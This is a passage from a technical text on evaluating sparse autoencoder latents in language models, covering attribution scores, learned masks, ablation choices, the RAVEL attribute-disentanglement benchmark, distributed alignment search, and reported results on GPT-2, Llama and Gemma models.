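$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,\left(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $w$ is the vector of probe weights, and $\bar h_i^{+}$ and $\bar h_i^{-}$ are the latent's mean values on inputs with and without the concept. The first factor is the amount that one unit of the latent adds to the probe's weighted sum. The second is how much more strongly the latent fires when the concept is present.

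Suppose two latents both have $d_i \cdot w = 0.8$. One is selective, with a mean activation of 2.0 on positive inputs and 0.5 on negative ones. The other has a mean activation of 2.0 on both.

$$0.8 \times (2.0 - 0.5) = 1.2 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times (2.0 - 2.0) = 0$$

Setting the selective latent to zero lowers the probe's sum by 1.6 on the average positive input and by 0.4 on the average negative one, so the gap between the two classes shrinks by 1.2. Zeroing the other latent lowers the sum by 1.6 in both classes and leaves the gap unchanged. Without the difference of means, the other latent would look more important than the selective one because it fires so much.

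The scores of all the latents add up to the gap in the probe's sum between the two classes, measured on the reconstructed activations, so each score is one latent's share of what the probe uses to tell the classes apart. This is exact only when the probe is applied to the layer that the SAE reconstructs. For a probe on a later layer, the share has to be estimated from gradients.

A negative score means that the latent narrows the gap. The erasure paper ranks latents by absolute score when removing a spurious concept from a classifier, and by signed score when comparing several classes, because only latents that contribute to a class matter in that case. A human or a language model can then discard latents that look unrelated to the concept.

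A latent can score high for a concept even when it also represents another one. In the earlier example of red and round objects, the latent for red round objects has a unit-length direction halfway between "red" and "round". Its product with a probe for red is 0.71, and its mean value is 1.27 on red objects and 0 on blue ones, so its score is 0.9. A latent for red alone would score 1.0. The mixed latent also scores 0.9 for "round", so the method would choose it for both concepts.

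### A learned mask

The third route lets the outcome of the edit determine the choice. Differential binary masking gives every unit a gate, which decides whether the unit keeps its own value or takes the value it has on a different input. Huang and colleagues applied it to the neurons of Llama2-7B, and in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues applied it to latents. Suppose that $x$ is a prompt about Paris and $x'$ is one about Tokyo. Each latent then gets the value

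$$h_i^{\text{new}} = (1 - g_i)\, h_i(x) + g_i\, h_i(x'), \qquad g_i = \sigma(m_i / T)$$

Here $m_i$ is a number learned for each latent, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how sharp the gate is. With $m_i = 0.05$, the gate is at 0.51 when $T = 1$, at 0.62 when $T = 0.1$ and at 0.99 when $T = 0.01$. With $m_i = -0.05$, the gate moves towards 0 as $T$ falls. Training starts at a high temperature, where gates are partly open and a small change in $m_i$ has an effect large enough to guide training. The temperature then falls until nearly every gate is fully open or shut. It went from 1 to 0.0001 in SAEBench, and from 0.01 to 0.0000001 in RAVEL.

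For a single task, such as changing the country, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} = \text{CE}\big(\text{output after the edit},\ \text{Japan}\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the desired answer. The second term is meant to keep the number of open gates small. This loss rewards changing the country and ignores any damage to other attributes, so the multi-task version adds a term for each attribute in the set $B$ that should stay the same:

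$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \text{CE}\big(\text{output for } b \text{ after the edit},\ \text{original value of } b\big)$$

If the prompt asks for the language of Paris, the answer should still be French. Huang and colleagues found that the multi-task mask generally worked better without the sparsity penalty, because opening unnecessary gates already increases the loss on the other attributes.

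### When the selector explains the score

A low score can result from how the latents were chosen. RAVEL's disentanglement score averages how often an edit changes the target attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. On cities and other entities not used for training, the SAE scored 48.6%, compared with 40.5% for swapping the entire activation, which makes no attempt at separation. Masks on ordinary neurons scored 52.2% with the single-task loss and 53.7% with the multi-task loss. This comparison changes both the units being edited and the method of selecting them, since a probe chose the latents while the masks were learned by trying out edits. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the SAE's deficit comes from its latents.

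SAEBench removes this handicap by training the multi-task mask on the latents themselves. That creates the opposite problem, because a high score may now come partly from the supervision. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half rewarding changes to the target and half rewarding preservation of the rest, so its training objective is almost the same as the test score. It can also combine impure latents. If one latent encodes country and a little language, the mask may select another whose language content happens to cancel the side effect, so the set isolates country even though neither latent does so alone.

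Karvonen and colleagues evaluate the mask on 3,000 separate examples, which guards against memorized answers but not against this kind of cancellation. Wider SAEs also give the mask more gates. A fair evaluation requires applying the same masking method to other units, such as neurons or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and crediting the SAE only with the separation beyond what those units achieve. The mask can only choose among existing units, whereas distributed alignment search learns new directions.

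The attribution score falls between the other two methods in how much supervision it uses. It uses labels for the concept but not the results of edits, so supervision has less opportunity to inflate the SAE's results. Its weakness is that it depends on one probe. If the probe has learned something correlated with the concept, the latents for that correlated feature will also score well.

### How many latents to allow

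The experimenter also has to choose how many latents to edit. Zeroing only one seldom does much harm but usually misses part of the concept, while zeroing all of them removes the concept along with everything else. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of units edited in RAVEL from about 1% to about 50%, larger sets generally changed the target attribute more often and preserved the other attributes less often.

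The erasure paper increased the number of latents until different SAEs got significantly different scores. It used up to 50 on Gemma-2-2B and needed more on larger models. This is a sensible way to build a test that can rank SAEs, but it is no reason to think a concept should occupy 50 latents. The paper calls the best number an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a given concept.

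SAEBench runs its two ablation tests with sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents and reports the results for 20, a number that a person could inspect by hand. The differences between types of SAE stay much the same from 5 to 50 latents but no longer hold at 500, so the ranking is fairly robust within the range where the test is useful. The absolute scores depend more on the number of latents, because the tests measure completeness only within a set of limited size. An SAE that spreads gender cleanly over 40 latents fails at 20 and may pass at 50.

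### Copying, clamping and zeroing

The edits differ mainly in the new values they give to the chosen latents.

Copying, also called an interchange intervention, takes the values from a different input. Huang and colleagues prefer it because the model has actually produced the copied values, whereas most conceivable edits set a representation to values that no input produces. The edited activation as a whole may still be a combination that never occurs, such as Tokyo's country with everything else from Paris.

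Clamping sets a latent to a fixed value, and steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. Either can change the activations much more than ordinary text does. SAEBench's test for removing dangerous biological knowledge sets 10 or 20 chosen latents to values between −25 and −200 whenever they fire. An SAE with a ReLU never produces negative values, so these edits are deliberately far outside the normal range. To limit side effects, the test accepts only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%.

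In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues prefer zero-ablation because, they argue, only a complete set of latents will pass. To test this argument, suppose ten latents each add 0.3 to a gender probe's sum, the sum is 0 on inputs without the concept, and the probe classifies the concept as present when the sum is above 1.5.

| Edit | Probe's sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | present |
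| One latent clamped to −20 times its usual value | −3.3 | absent |
| One latent zeroed | 2.7 | present |
| Six latents zeroed | 1.2 | absent |
| All ten zeroed | 0 | absent |

Clamping one of the ten latents is enough to reverse the answer, even with the other nine unchanged, whereas zeroing it has little effect. The argument holds so far, and it also applies to copying values. If the ten latents stood for France and six of them took their values from Tokyo, Japan would outweigh France by 1.8 to 1.2, and the model might well answer "Japan" with four French latents still in place.

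The fourth row weakens the argument, because zeroing six latents is enough to stop the original probe from detecting the concept even though 40% of it remains. A new probe trained on the edited activations could still detect it without error. SAEBench keeps the original probe, so failing its test shows that an SAE's latent set is incomplete, but an SAE can also pass with an incomplete set. The test would have to train a new probe after the edit to establish completeness.

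The argument also doesn't depend on setting the latents to zero. Copying their values from an input without the concept, or using any other neutral value, would remove the same amount. The edit needs to remove the concept without pushing the representation in the opposite direction.

Zero is also not always a neutral value. It is the usual value for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, but a latent that is nearly always active may never take it. A combination of zeros can also be abnormal even when each zero is ordinary. For example, an Othello square is always mine, yours or empty, so zeroing the latents for all three describes a square that cannot exist. A model may react to such a state in ways unrelated to the concept. SAEBench's ablation tests partly avoid this problem because they use the output of a linear probe instead of the model's output, and a given change to the probe's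 input has the same effect whatever the starting input. However, as in the attribution example, zeroing can still lower the sum for both classes and move some inputs across a fixed threshold.

### The reconstruction error

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. The difference is the reconstruction error,

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

and the researcher has to decide what to do with it after editing the latents. One option is to add $e$ back, which is what the earlier editing formula does. The other is to leave $e$ out, so that the model continues from the SAE's version of the activation.

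SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back in its ablation tests so that a large error doesn't disturb the result. It omits the error in RAVEL because including it lowered the share of successful changes and also lowered the overall score, often by about 0.02.

Karvonen and colleagues report this drop without explaining it, but a plausible reason is that the error still contains information about the original country. Suppose the SAE captures 80% of the activation's information about which country Paris is in, and the other 20% is in the error. Copying the country latents from Tokyo and adding the error back gives an activation that is 80% Japanese and still 20% French, which makes the switch harder.

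Omitting the error therefore favours the SAE, because it removes information that the latents failed to capture. But it can also make unrelated answers wrong, because the model runs on an altered activation even when no latent has been changed. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful an SAE is to the model. Their other methods rotate the activation or select neurons, which loses no information, so there is no error to include or omit.

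If the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, zero-ablating every gender latent still leaves any gender information the SAE did not reconstruct. The test then measures how fully the SAE reconstructs the concept as well as how complete the chosen set of latents is.

### Discovery scores and actual effects

Both the sparse probe and the attribution score choose latents from associations in observed activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how well such associations predict the effect of an edit. The probe-implied change is the slope from regressing the model's output on a latent's activity, multiplied by the size of the edit. The actual effect is how much the edit changes the output. They also use an intermediate prediction from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation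 moves in each direction. They call this prediction "attribution", but it concerns the model's output, unlike the attribution score above, which concerns a probe.

Guo and colleagues give a small example in which regression mispredicts the effect of an edit. Two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, but changing the first entry alone does not affect the output. More observations would not help, because the two entries never differ in the data. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the observed activations do not vary, those observations cannot determine even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the model.

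They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each. The 8,828 prompts came from eleven tasks and included "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The output was the log-probability of the right answer. They chose latents on 80% of the prompts and measured effects on the rest, always within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, the regression would mostly have picked up differences between answers.

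- **Steering.** They took the latents with the largest regression slopes and steered each by a small amount. The slopes overstated the actual effect by a factor of about 130 to 400, depending on the model. The gradient was closer for all 380 combinations of latent and task.
- **Zero-ablation.** They zeroed single latents picked by FDFI, an importance test that also uses only observed data. Where the output changed, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%.
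- **Choosing sets.** They zeroed sets of up to ten latents on prompts not used to choose them. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or regression slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Against FDFI they won in 23 of the 28, and the average advantage was not statistically clear.

The probe does worse than chance on zero-ablation because it reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the scoring counts that as a mistake. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects. The steering result is more convincing because a simulation showed that sampling noise could not explain the size of the gap. The gradient also has limits, since its predictions were off by more than half for most of the FDFI latents when steering reached five times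 a latent's highest observed value.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with one case, which they picked afterwards. On the prompt about Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that FDFI ranks first raises this to 0.353, while zeroing the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, although the second edit is only a quarter as large.

They also report that more than 99% of a typical zero-ablation edit, by length, points outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. This is weak evidence that zeroing produces abnormal activations. Each group has at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 10 directions, while the activation at each token has between 768 and 4,096 entries. Almost any edit would fall outside so small a range.

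The findings matter most when a probe chooses the latents and the score depends on the model's answers, as with the SAE in the original RAVEL experiments. They are less of a problem for SAEBench's ablation tests, where a probe both guides the choice of latents and measures the result. Those tests are meant to measure the change in the probe, though that change may be weak evidence of what the model would do. Choosing latents by gradient would probably make edits affect the output more, but Guo and colleagues measured only the effect on the right answer, not whether the edits left other concepts unchanged. A latent that mixes several concepts could have a large effect because it changes all of them.

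## Changing one attribute of an entity: the RAVEL test

A language model that can name Paris's continent can usually also name its country and language. RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether a researcher can find the part of an activation that holds one of these facts and change that fact without changing the others. Huang and colleagues designed it for any method that divides an activation into parts, so the same test applies to neurons, SAE latents and learned directions.

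### Entities, attributes and prompts

An attribute is a concept that takes a value for an entity. For example, "country" has the value "France" for Paris. RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
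| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues deliberately included attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country entails its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone makes the country easier to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, though both are written as numbers in the same format.

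RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt names an entity and leaves one of its attributes to be filled in, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts give worked examples first or use a data format such as JSON. An entity prompt mentions an entity but leaves nothing to be filled in, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Entity prompts come from Wikipedia.

Before testing a model, the researchers discarded most of the facts it got wrong, because a wrong answer after an edit means little if the answer was already wrong. For Llama2-7B they kept 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. The model answered 97.1% of the remaining city prompts correctly. They counted a latitude or longitude as correct if it was within two degrees of the true one.

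RAVEL has two settings. The entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, with the same prompt templates throughout. This tests whether latents chosen on some cities also work on cities that were not used to choose them. The context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

### From Paris to Tokyo

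Suppose a researcher has chosen a latent set for "continent". She runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", encodes the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" with the SAE, and records the values of the chosen latents. She then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and encodes the activation at the last token of "Paris". She overwrites the chosen latents with the values from Tokyo, decodes the result, and lets the model continue from the edited activation. This is called an interchange intervention. If the latents represent the continent, the model should output "Asia" instead of "Europe".

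She then makes the same edit on the prompt "People in Paris speak". The correct answer is still "French" because she meant to change only the continent. If the model answers "Japanese", the latents also encode the language, or information from which the model derives it.

| Prompt | Before the edit | Wanted after the edit | Evidence of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | – |
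| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |

The same edit has to work for both prompts, because a model like Llama2-7B computes the activation at each token only from that token and the ones before it. In a prompt that begins with "Paris", the activation at that token cannot depend on the question that follows. A single edited activation must therefore change the answer to one question and preserve the answers to all the others.

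### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let $x$ be a prompt about entity $E$, let $x'$ be a prompt about another entity $E'$, and let $M_F(x, x')$ be the model's answer to $x$ after the latent set $F$ has taken its values from $x'$. For the target attribute $A$, the Cause score is the share of edits that produce the new entity's value:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[M_F(x_A, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

Here $x_A$ is a prompt that asks for $A$, and $A_{E'}$ is the value of $A$ for $E'$. The isolation score, Iso, is the share of edits that leave the original value of another attribute in place, averaged over the set $B$ of all the other attributes:

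$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \Pr\big[M_F(x_b, x') = b_E\big]$$

The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

In an invented example, a latent set for "language" is tested against continent and country. After the edit, the model gives the new language in 70% of cases, so Cause is 0.70. It still gives the original continent in 90% of cases and the original country in 50%.

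$$\text{Iso} = \frac{0.90 + 0.50}{2} = 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{Disentangle} = \frac{0.70 + 0.70}{2} = 0.70$$

The edit scores 0.70 even though it damages the country attribute half of the time. A much weaker edit that changes the language in 40% of cases and never damages anything else gets the same score. Researchers therefore have to look at the separate scores to find out whether the latents for language are mixed with those for country.

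The number of attributes also affects the scores, because Iso is an average over the other attributes. Suppose an edit to the country always succeeds but also always changes the language and nothing else. Iso is 0.80 if there are five attributes besides the country and 0.50 if there are two, so Disentangle is 0.90 or 0.75 for the same edit.

### What an edit that does nothing would score

An edit that has no effect never changes the target, so its Cause is 0. It never damages another attribute either, so its Iso is 1, and Disentangle comes out at 0.5. This baseline is an inference from the formulas, not a result that Huang and colleagues report. It becomes clearer when the formula is rearranged:

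$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause} - (1 - \text{Iso})\big]$$

The term $1 - \text{Iso}$ is the rate at which the edit spoils other attributes, so a score above 0.5 means that the edit changes its target more often than it spoils the rest. Perfectly swapping every attribute of Paris for Tokyo's would give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, and so a score of 0.5 again.

The exact baseline depends on the data. Llama2-7B gets about 3% of the city prompts wrong without any edit, so doing nothing would score about 0.97 on Iso and about 0.49 on Disentangle. Pairs of entities that share a value, if the test includes them, would raise the baseline, because an unchanged "Europe" counts as a success when Paris takes its continent from Rome.

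Some published scores are almost exactly at this baseline. When Huang and colleagues tried to change the birth years of Nobel laureates with a mask on neurons, the mask had almost no effect. Cause was 0.3% and Iso was 98.6%, for a Disentangle score of 49.5%.

### Distributed alignment search

The strongest methods on RAVEL are forms of distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small number $k$ of perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together carry the target attribute. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $W$, the edit is

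$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W^\top W\,(x' - x)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are now the two activations. The edit replaces the position of $x$ along each learned direction with that of $x'$ and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions alone.

Training starts from random directions. For each pair of prompts, the researcher makes the edit, compares the model's answer with the desired answer, and adjusts $W$, but not the language model's own weights, to make the desired answer more likely. Unlike an SAE, DAS therefore needs training examples labelled with the answer the model should give after a successful edit.

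A case with two numbers per activation shows what DAS can do that choosing neurons cannot. Let $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ be the direction for country and $v = (0.71, -0.71)$ the direction for language. Let Paris be $u + v$ and Tokyo be $-u - v$:

| Activation | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.41 | 0 |
| Tokyo | −1.41 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's first entry | −1.41 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's second entry | 1.41 | 0 |
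| Paris with Tokyo's position along $u$ | 0 | −1.41 |

Copying the first entry changes all of Paris's attributes to Tokyo's, and copying the second changes nothing. Only the swap along $u$ gives Tokyo's country while keeping Paris's language.

Plain DAS is trained only to change the target. Huang and colleagues also introduced a multi-task version with the same extra loss terms as the multi-task mask. They tried between 32 and 2,048 directions, and larger numbers worked better for most attributes.

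### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues edited a single activation each time, at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types. The adversarial probe searches for directions that, when removed, leave a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
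| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did no better than an edit with no effect, which scores about 50. It beat full replacement by eight points on new entities, but full replacement scores well below the 50 that a perfect swap would get. Full replacement evidently disrupts the old answers more reliably than it produces the new ones, probably because it changes one activation at one layer while traces of the original entity remain elsewhere in the model.

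Multi-task DAS scores highest in both settings. A score of 60.1 means that its edits changed the target attribute only about 20 percentage points more often than they changed an attribute that should have stayed the same.

The scores for individual attributes show where the SAE failed. These are for cities that played no part in training, in percent:

| Target | SAE, Cause | SAE, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
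|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

For five of the six attributes, the SAE edit rarely changed the target attribute. Its high isolation on those five is not evidence of clean latents, because an edit with little effect also leaves the other attributes mostly unchanged. The country edit worked in 70% of cases, but it also changed the other attributes in almost 60%.

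How the researchers chose settings may have contributed to this pattern. For each attribute, they kept the number of latents that gave the best Disentangle score. If no choice of latents separates the attribute, this rule tends to favour an edit that has little effect, which scores near 50, over a strong one that also changes answers about other attributes.

Multi-task DAS also did poorly on unseen verbs, where its Cause score of 8.8% and Iso score of 90.2% average to 49.5%. Nearly every verb has its own past tense, so a method trained on some verbs learns little about the past tenses of others. Linear probes trained on one group of verbs predicted none of the past tenses in another group correctly, while probes for continent were 96% accurate on unseen cities. Part of the gap between attributes therefore comes from how often their values recur, rather than from how well a method separates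 the attributes.

The SAE result comes from one 2024 design, trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, so a better SAE might have scored higher.

### Attributes that resist separation

Some attributes could be changed separately only when the training required it. When Huang and colleagues edited the directions that plain DAS had found for "continent", the time zone also changed in 62% of cases, no doubt partly because most time zones in the data have names such as "Europe/Moscow". The multi-task version of DAS largely removed this side effect. Language and continent could also be separated.

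Country and language remained hard to separate even with multi-task training, as did latitude and longitude. For "language", multi-task training raised Iso from 36.3% to 86.4% but lowered Cause from 74.0% to 51.7%, so the edit isolated the attribute better but worked less often.

Huang and colleagues suggest that such pairs reveal how the model organises its knowledge. Their best evidence is that all five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, despite having different training objectives. But all five methods edit a single activation and replace a linear part of it. (A mask on neurons does this too, since a group of neurons is a set of directions.) If a model stores country and language in a way that only a curved boundary can separate, or spreads them over several tokens, all five will fail to separate them.

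Later work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components made substantial improvements in a competition on locating concepts inside language models. The competition covered several tasks, so the result does not show that country and language in particular can be separated. Results from non-linear methods are also harder to interpret. Muratore and Mathis (2026) used only linear maps in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* because a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence about the model.

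The model may instead work out the language from the country in a later layer. Changing the country at an earlier layer would then correctly change the language too. Huang and colleagues call this a "ripple effect", but RAVEL would still count it as a failure of isolation.

The results by layer fit this account, though they do not prove it. In the 32-layer model, Iso for the country directions found by multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, so the country could be edited there, but editing it disrupted other attributes more than it did at layer 16. Before layer 8, the directions did not generalize to unseen cities. Huang and colleagues conclude that attributes gradually become disentangled as the model processes the text.

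A related problem arises when one attribute entails another. An edit that changes Paris's country to Japan but keeps its continent as Europe leaves the model with two answers that cannot both be true. A model could still store the two attributes separately, and experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does.

A success in these experiments proves more than a failure. If one method changes the country and keeps the continent, an edit that separates the two exists, whereas a better method might still succeed after many others have failed. Even a success is limited evidence, because a learned subspace can alter the output through a pathway unrelated to the concept it is named after, as Muratore and Mathis note.

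DAS can serve as an upper benchmark for SAEs, as linear probes did for the chess model. If DAS separates two attributes in the same activation and the SAE latents do not, the problem is in the SAE or the choice of latents.

### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied this comparison to country and continent, an entailed pair. They tested four published SAEs: one by Joseph Bloom, two from Apollo Research, and one from OpenAI that uses a TopK design. Apollo trained both of its SAEs to preserve the model's output in addition to the usual goals, and trained one of them to preserve the activations in later layers as well.

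GPT-2 small is a weak model, so the test gave it every advantage. Each prompt began with five worked examples, and the researchers kept only cities that the model knew and whose names were a single token, which left 40. These gave 1,600 edits aimed at the country and 1,600 aimed at the continent, which the researchers divided at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They used learned masks to choose the latents, and the same kind of mask on neurons served as a baseline. The Disentangle scores, in percent, were:

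| Units edited | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, output only | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

DAS shows that an edit to GPT-2 small can change a city's country without changing its continent. Editing layer 1 along the directions DAS found gave the new country in 94% of cases and kept the old continent in 93%, so the model can be made to place a city in both Japan and Europe. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE whose latents spanned the same directions would have matched DAS, so the model did not prevent the SAEs from doing as well.

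The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three did worse. But editing the neurons may have achieved very little. The 1,600 edits correspond to all pairings of 40 cities with 40 cities, and many of these pairs share a continent. If 45% do, which is a guess, an edit that is meant to change the continent but does nothing gets the continent right in 45% of cases and the country right in 100%, for a score of 73. An edit that is meant to change only the country but swaps every attribute also scores 73, because it gets the country right in 100% of cases and the continent right in 45%.

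The masks on neurons behaved much like these two trivial edits. At layer 1, the mask for "country" replaced 89% of the neurons, and the model gave the right country in 96% of cases and the right continent in 46%. The mask for "continent" replaced only 12% of the neurons, and the model gave the right country in 97% of cases and the right continent in 48%. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies at this layer were within five points of these. These results suggest that neither the neurons nor the best SAE usefully separated country from continent, though this goes beyond what Chaudhary and Geiger claim. Their plots include a baseline for an empty intervention, which is the right comparison.

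The other SAEs scored below this level partly because their reconstructions damaged the model even before any edit. With Bloom's SAE at layer 1, GPT-2 small kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE. With the Apollo SAE trained to preserve later layers, the model kept 1% or less of this knowledge at layer 1, yet edits with it gave the right country in more than 80% of cases, which is hard to explain.

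### RAVEL in SAEBench

The SAEBench version of RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues added to the benchmark in March 2025, is now the main one for comparing SAEs. It runs on Gemma-2-2B, uses a multi-task mask to choose the latents, and leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error.

The test covers two of the five entity types, cities and Nobel laureates. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for laureates. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. If a name has several tokens, they edit only the last one. RAVEL is the slowest of the eight evaluations, at about 45 minutes per SAE.

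As a skyline, they trained DAS directions and a mask together with the multi-task objective, and reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. They trained for ten passes over the data instead of two because this method has more parameters. The result shows that Gemma-2-2B has directions that change the chosen attributes with few side effects, so a lack of such directions cannot explain an SAE's low score.

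The 0.87 here and the 60.1% for multi-task DAS in the original come from different sets of attributes, so the gap does not show that Gemma-2-2B stores attributes more separately than Llama2-7B. SAEBench leaves out latitude, longitude and verbs, on which the original method did no better than an edit that changes nothing, but it keeps country and language. SAEBench also has only three attributes for each type, so damage to one lowers Iso more, because Iso averages over two other attributes instead of up to five.

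Among SAEs, scores generally rise with the number of active latents and also depend on the SAE's design. Several later papers have used the test to check new designs. *C²R* (2026) added a training constraint meant to stop concepts from splitting across latents, and reports a RAVEL score comparable to that of the same SAE without the constraint. This result shows only that the constraint did no harm on RAVEL, and is little evidence of how well either version separates attributes.

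A single score can mislead when it is reported without a baseline. *AdaptiveK* (2025) presents an SAE that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input. It reports a score of 0.65 for leaving unrelated attributes unchanged, and includes this in its evidence for "exceptionally clean separation between different concepts and attributes". If 0.65 is an isolation score, about a third of the answers about unrelated attributes were wrong after the edit. An edit that did nothing would score close to 1, so 0.65 is informative only alongside the Cause score.

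### Results on newer models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with neurons and DAS across several tasks and models in *MIB*, a general benchmark for interpretability methods. DAS did best, and SAE latents were no better than neurons. One task is a version of RAVEL about the continent, country and language of cities. Half of its test pairs are about the edited attribute and half are about another, so accuracy on this task is close to a Disentangle score.

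Muratore and Mathis reprint these results and add a control, in which they swap a randomly chosen subspace between the two cities. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, at its best layer.

| Units edited | Gemma-2-2B, continent | Gemma-2-2B, country | Gemma-2-2B, language | Llama-3.1-8B, continent | Llama-3.1-8B, country | Llama-3.1-8B, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
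| Full replacement | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The random subspace provides a check on the baseline inferred earlier. Swapping a small random part of an activation should have almost no effect on the answers, so it should score about the same as doing nothing. It scores 51 for "country", since two cities are seldom in the same country, and 62 for "continent". An edit with no effect would score 62 if 24% of the pairs shared a continent, which is plausible with six continents to choose from. The baseline is therefore near 50 only for attributes with many values, and has to be calculated separately for each of the others.

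Relative to this control, SAE latents gain 10 points on continent in both models, 5 or 6 on country, and 4 or none on language. DAS gains 13 to 23 points across all six columns. The SAEs beat neurons by one point in two columns and lose to them by up to nine points in the other four. SAE latents therefore separate continent to some extent, but choosing neurons would have worked about as well.

These tasks are hard for DAS too. It scores only 67% and 64% on country, well below its scores on GPT-2 small, where the researchers had kept just 40 well-known cities and one pair of attributes. It is still unclear how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the models and how much from the method.

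DAS also needs labels for the answer that each edit should produce. Muratore and Mathis tried to remove this requirement with a method that learns a subspace from the model's own answers to the two prompts. A researcher must first list the possible values and state when an edit should change the answer. At the best layer, the method scored between 60% and 80%, higher than the SAE latents but lower than DAS in all six columns.

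## Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier

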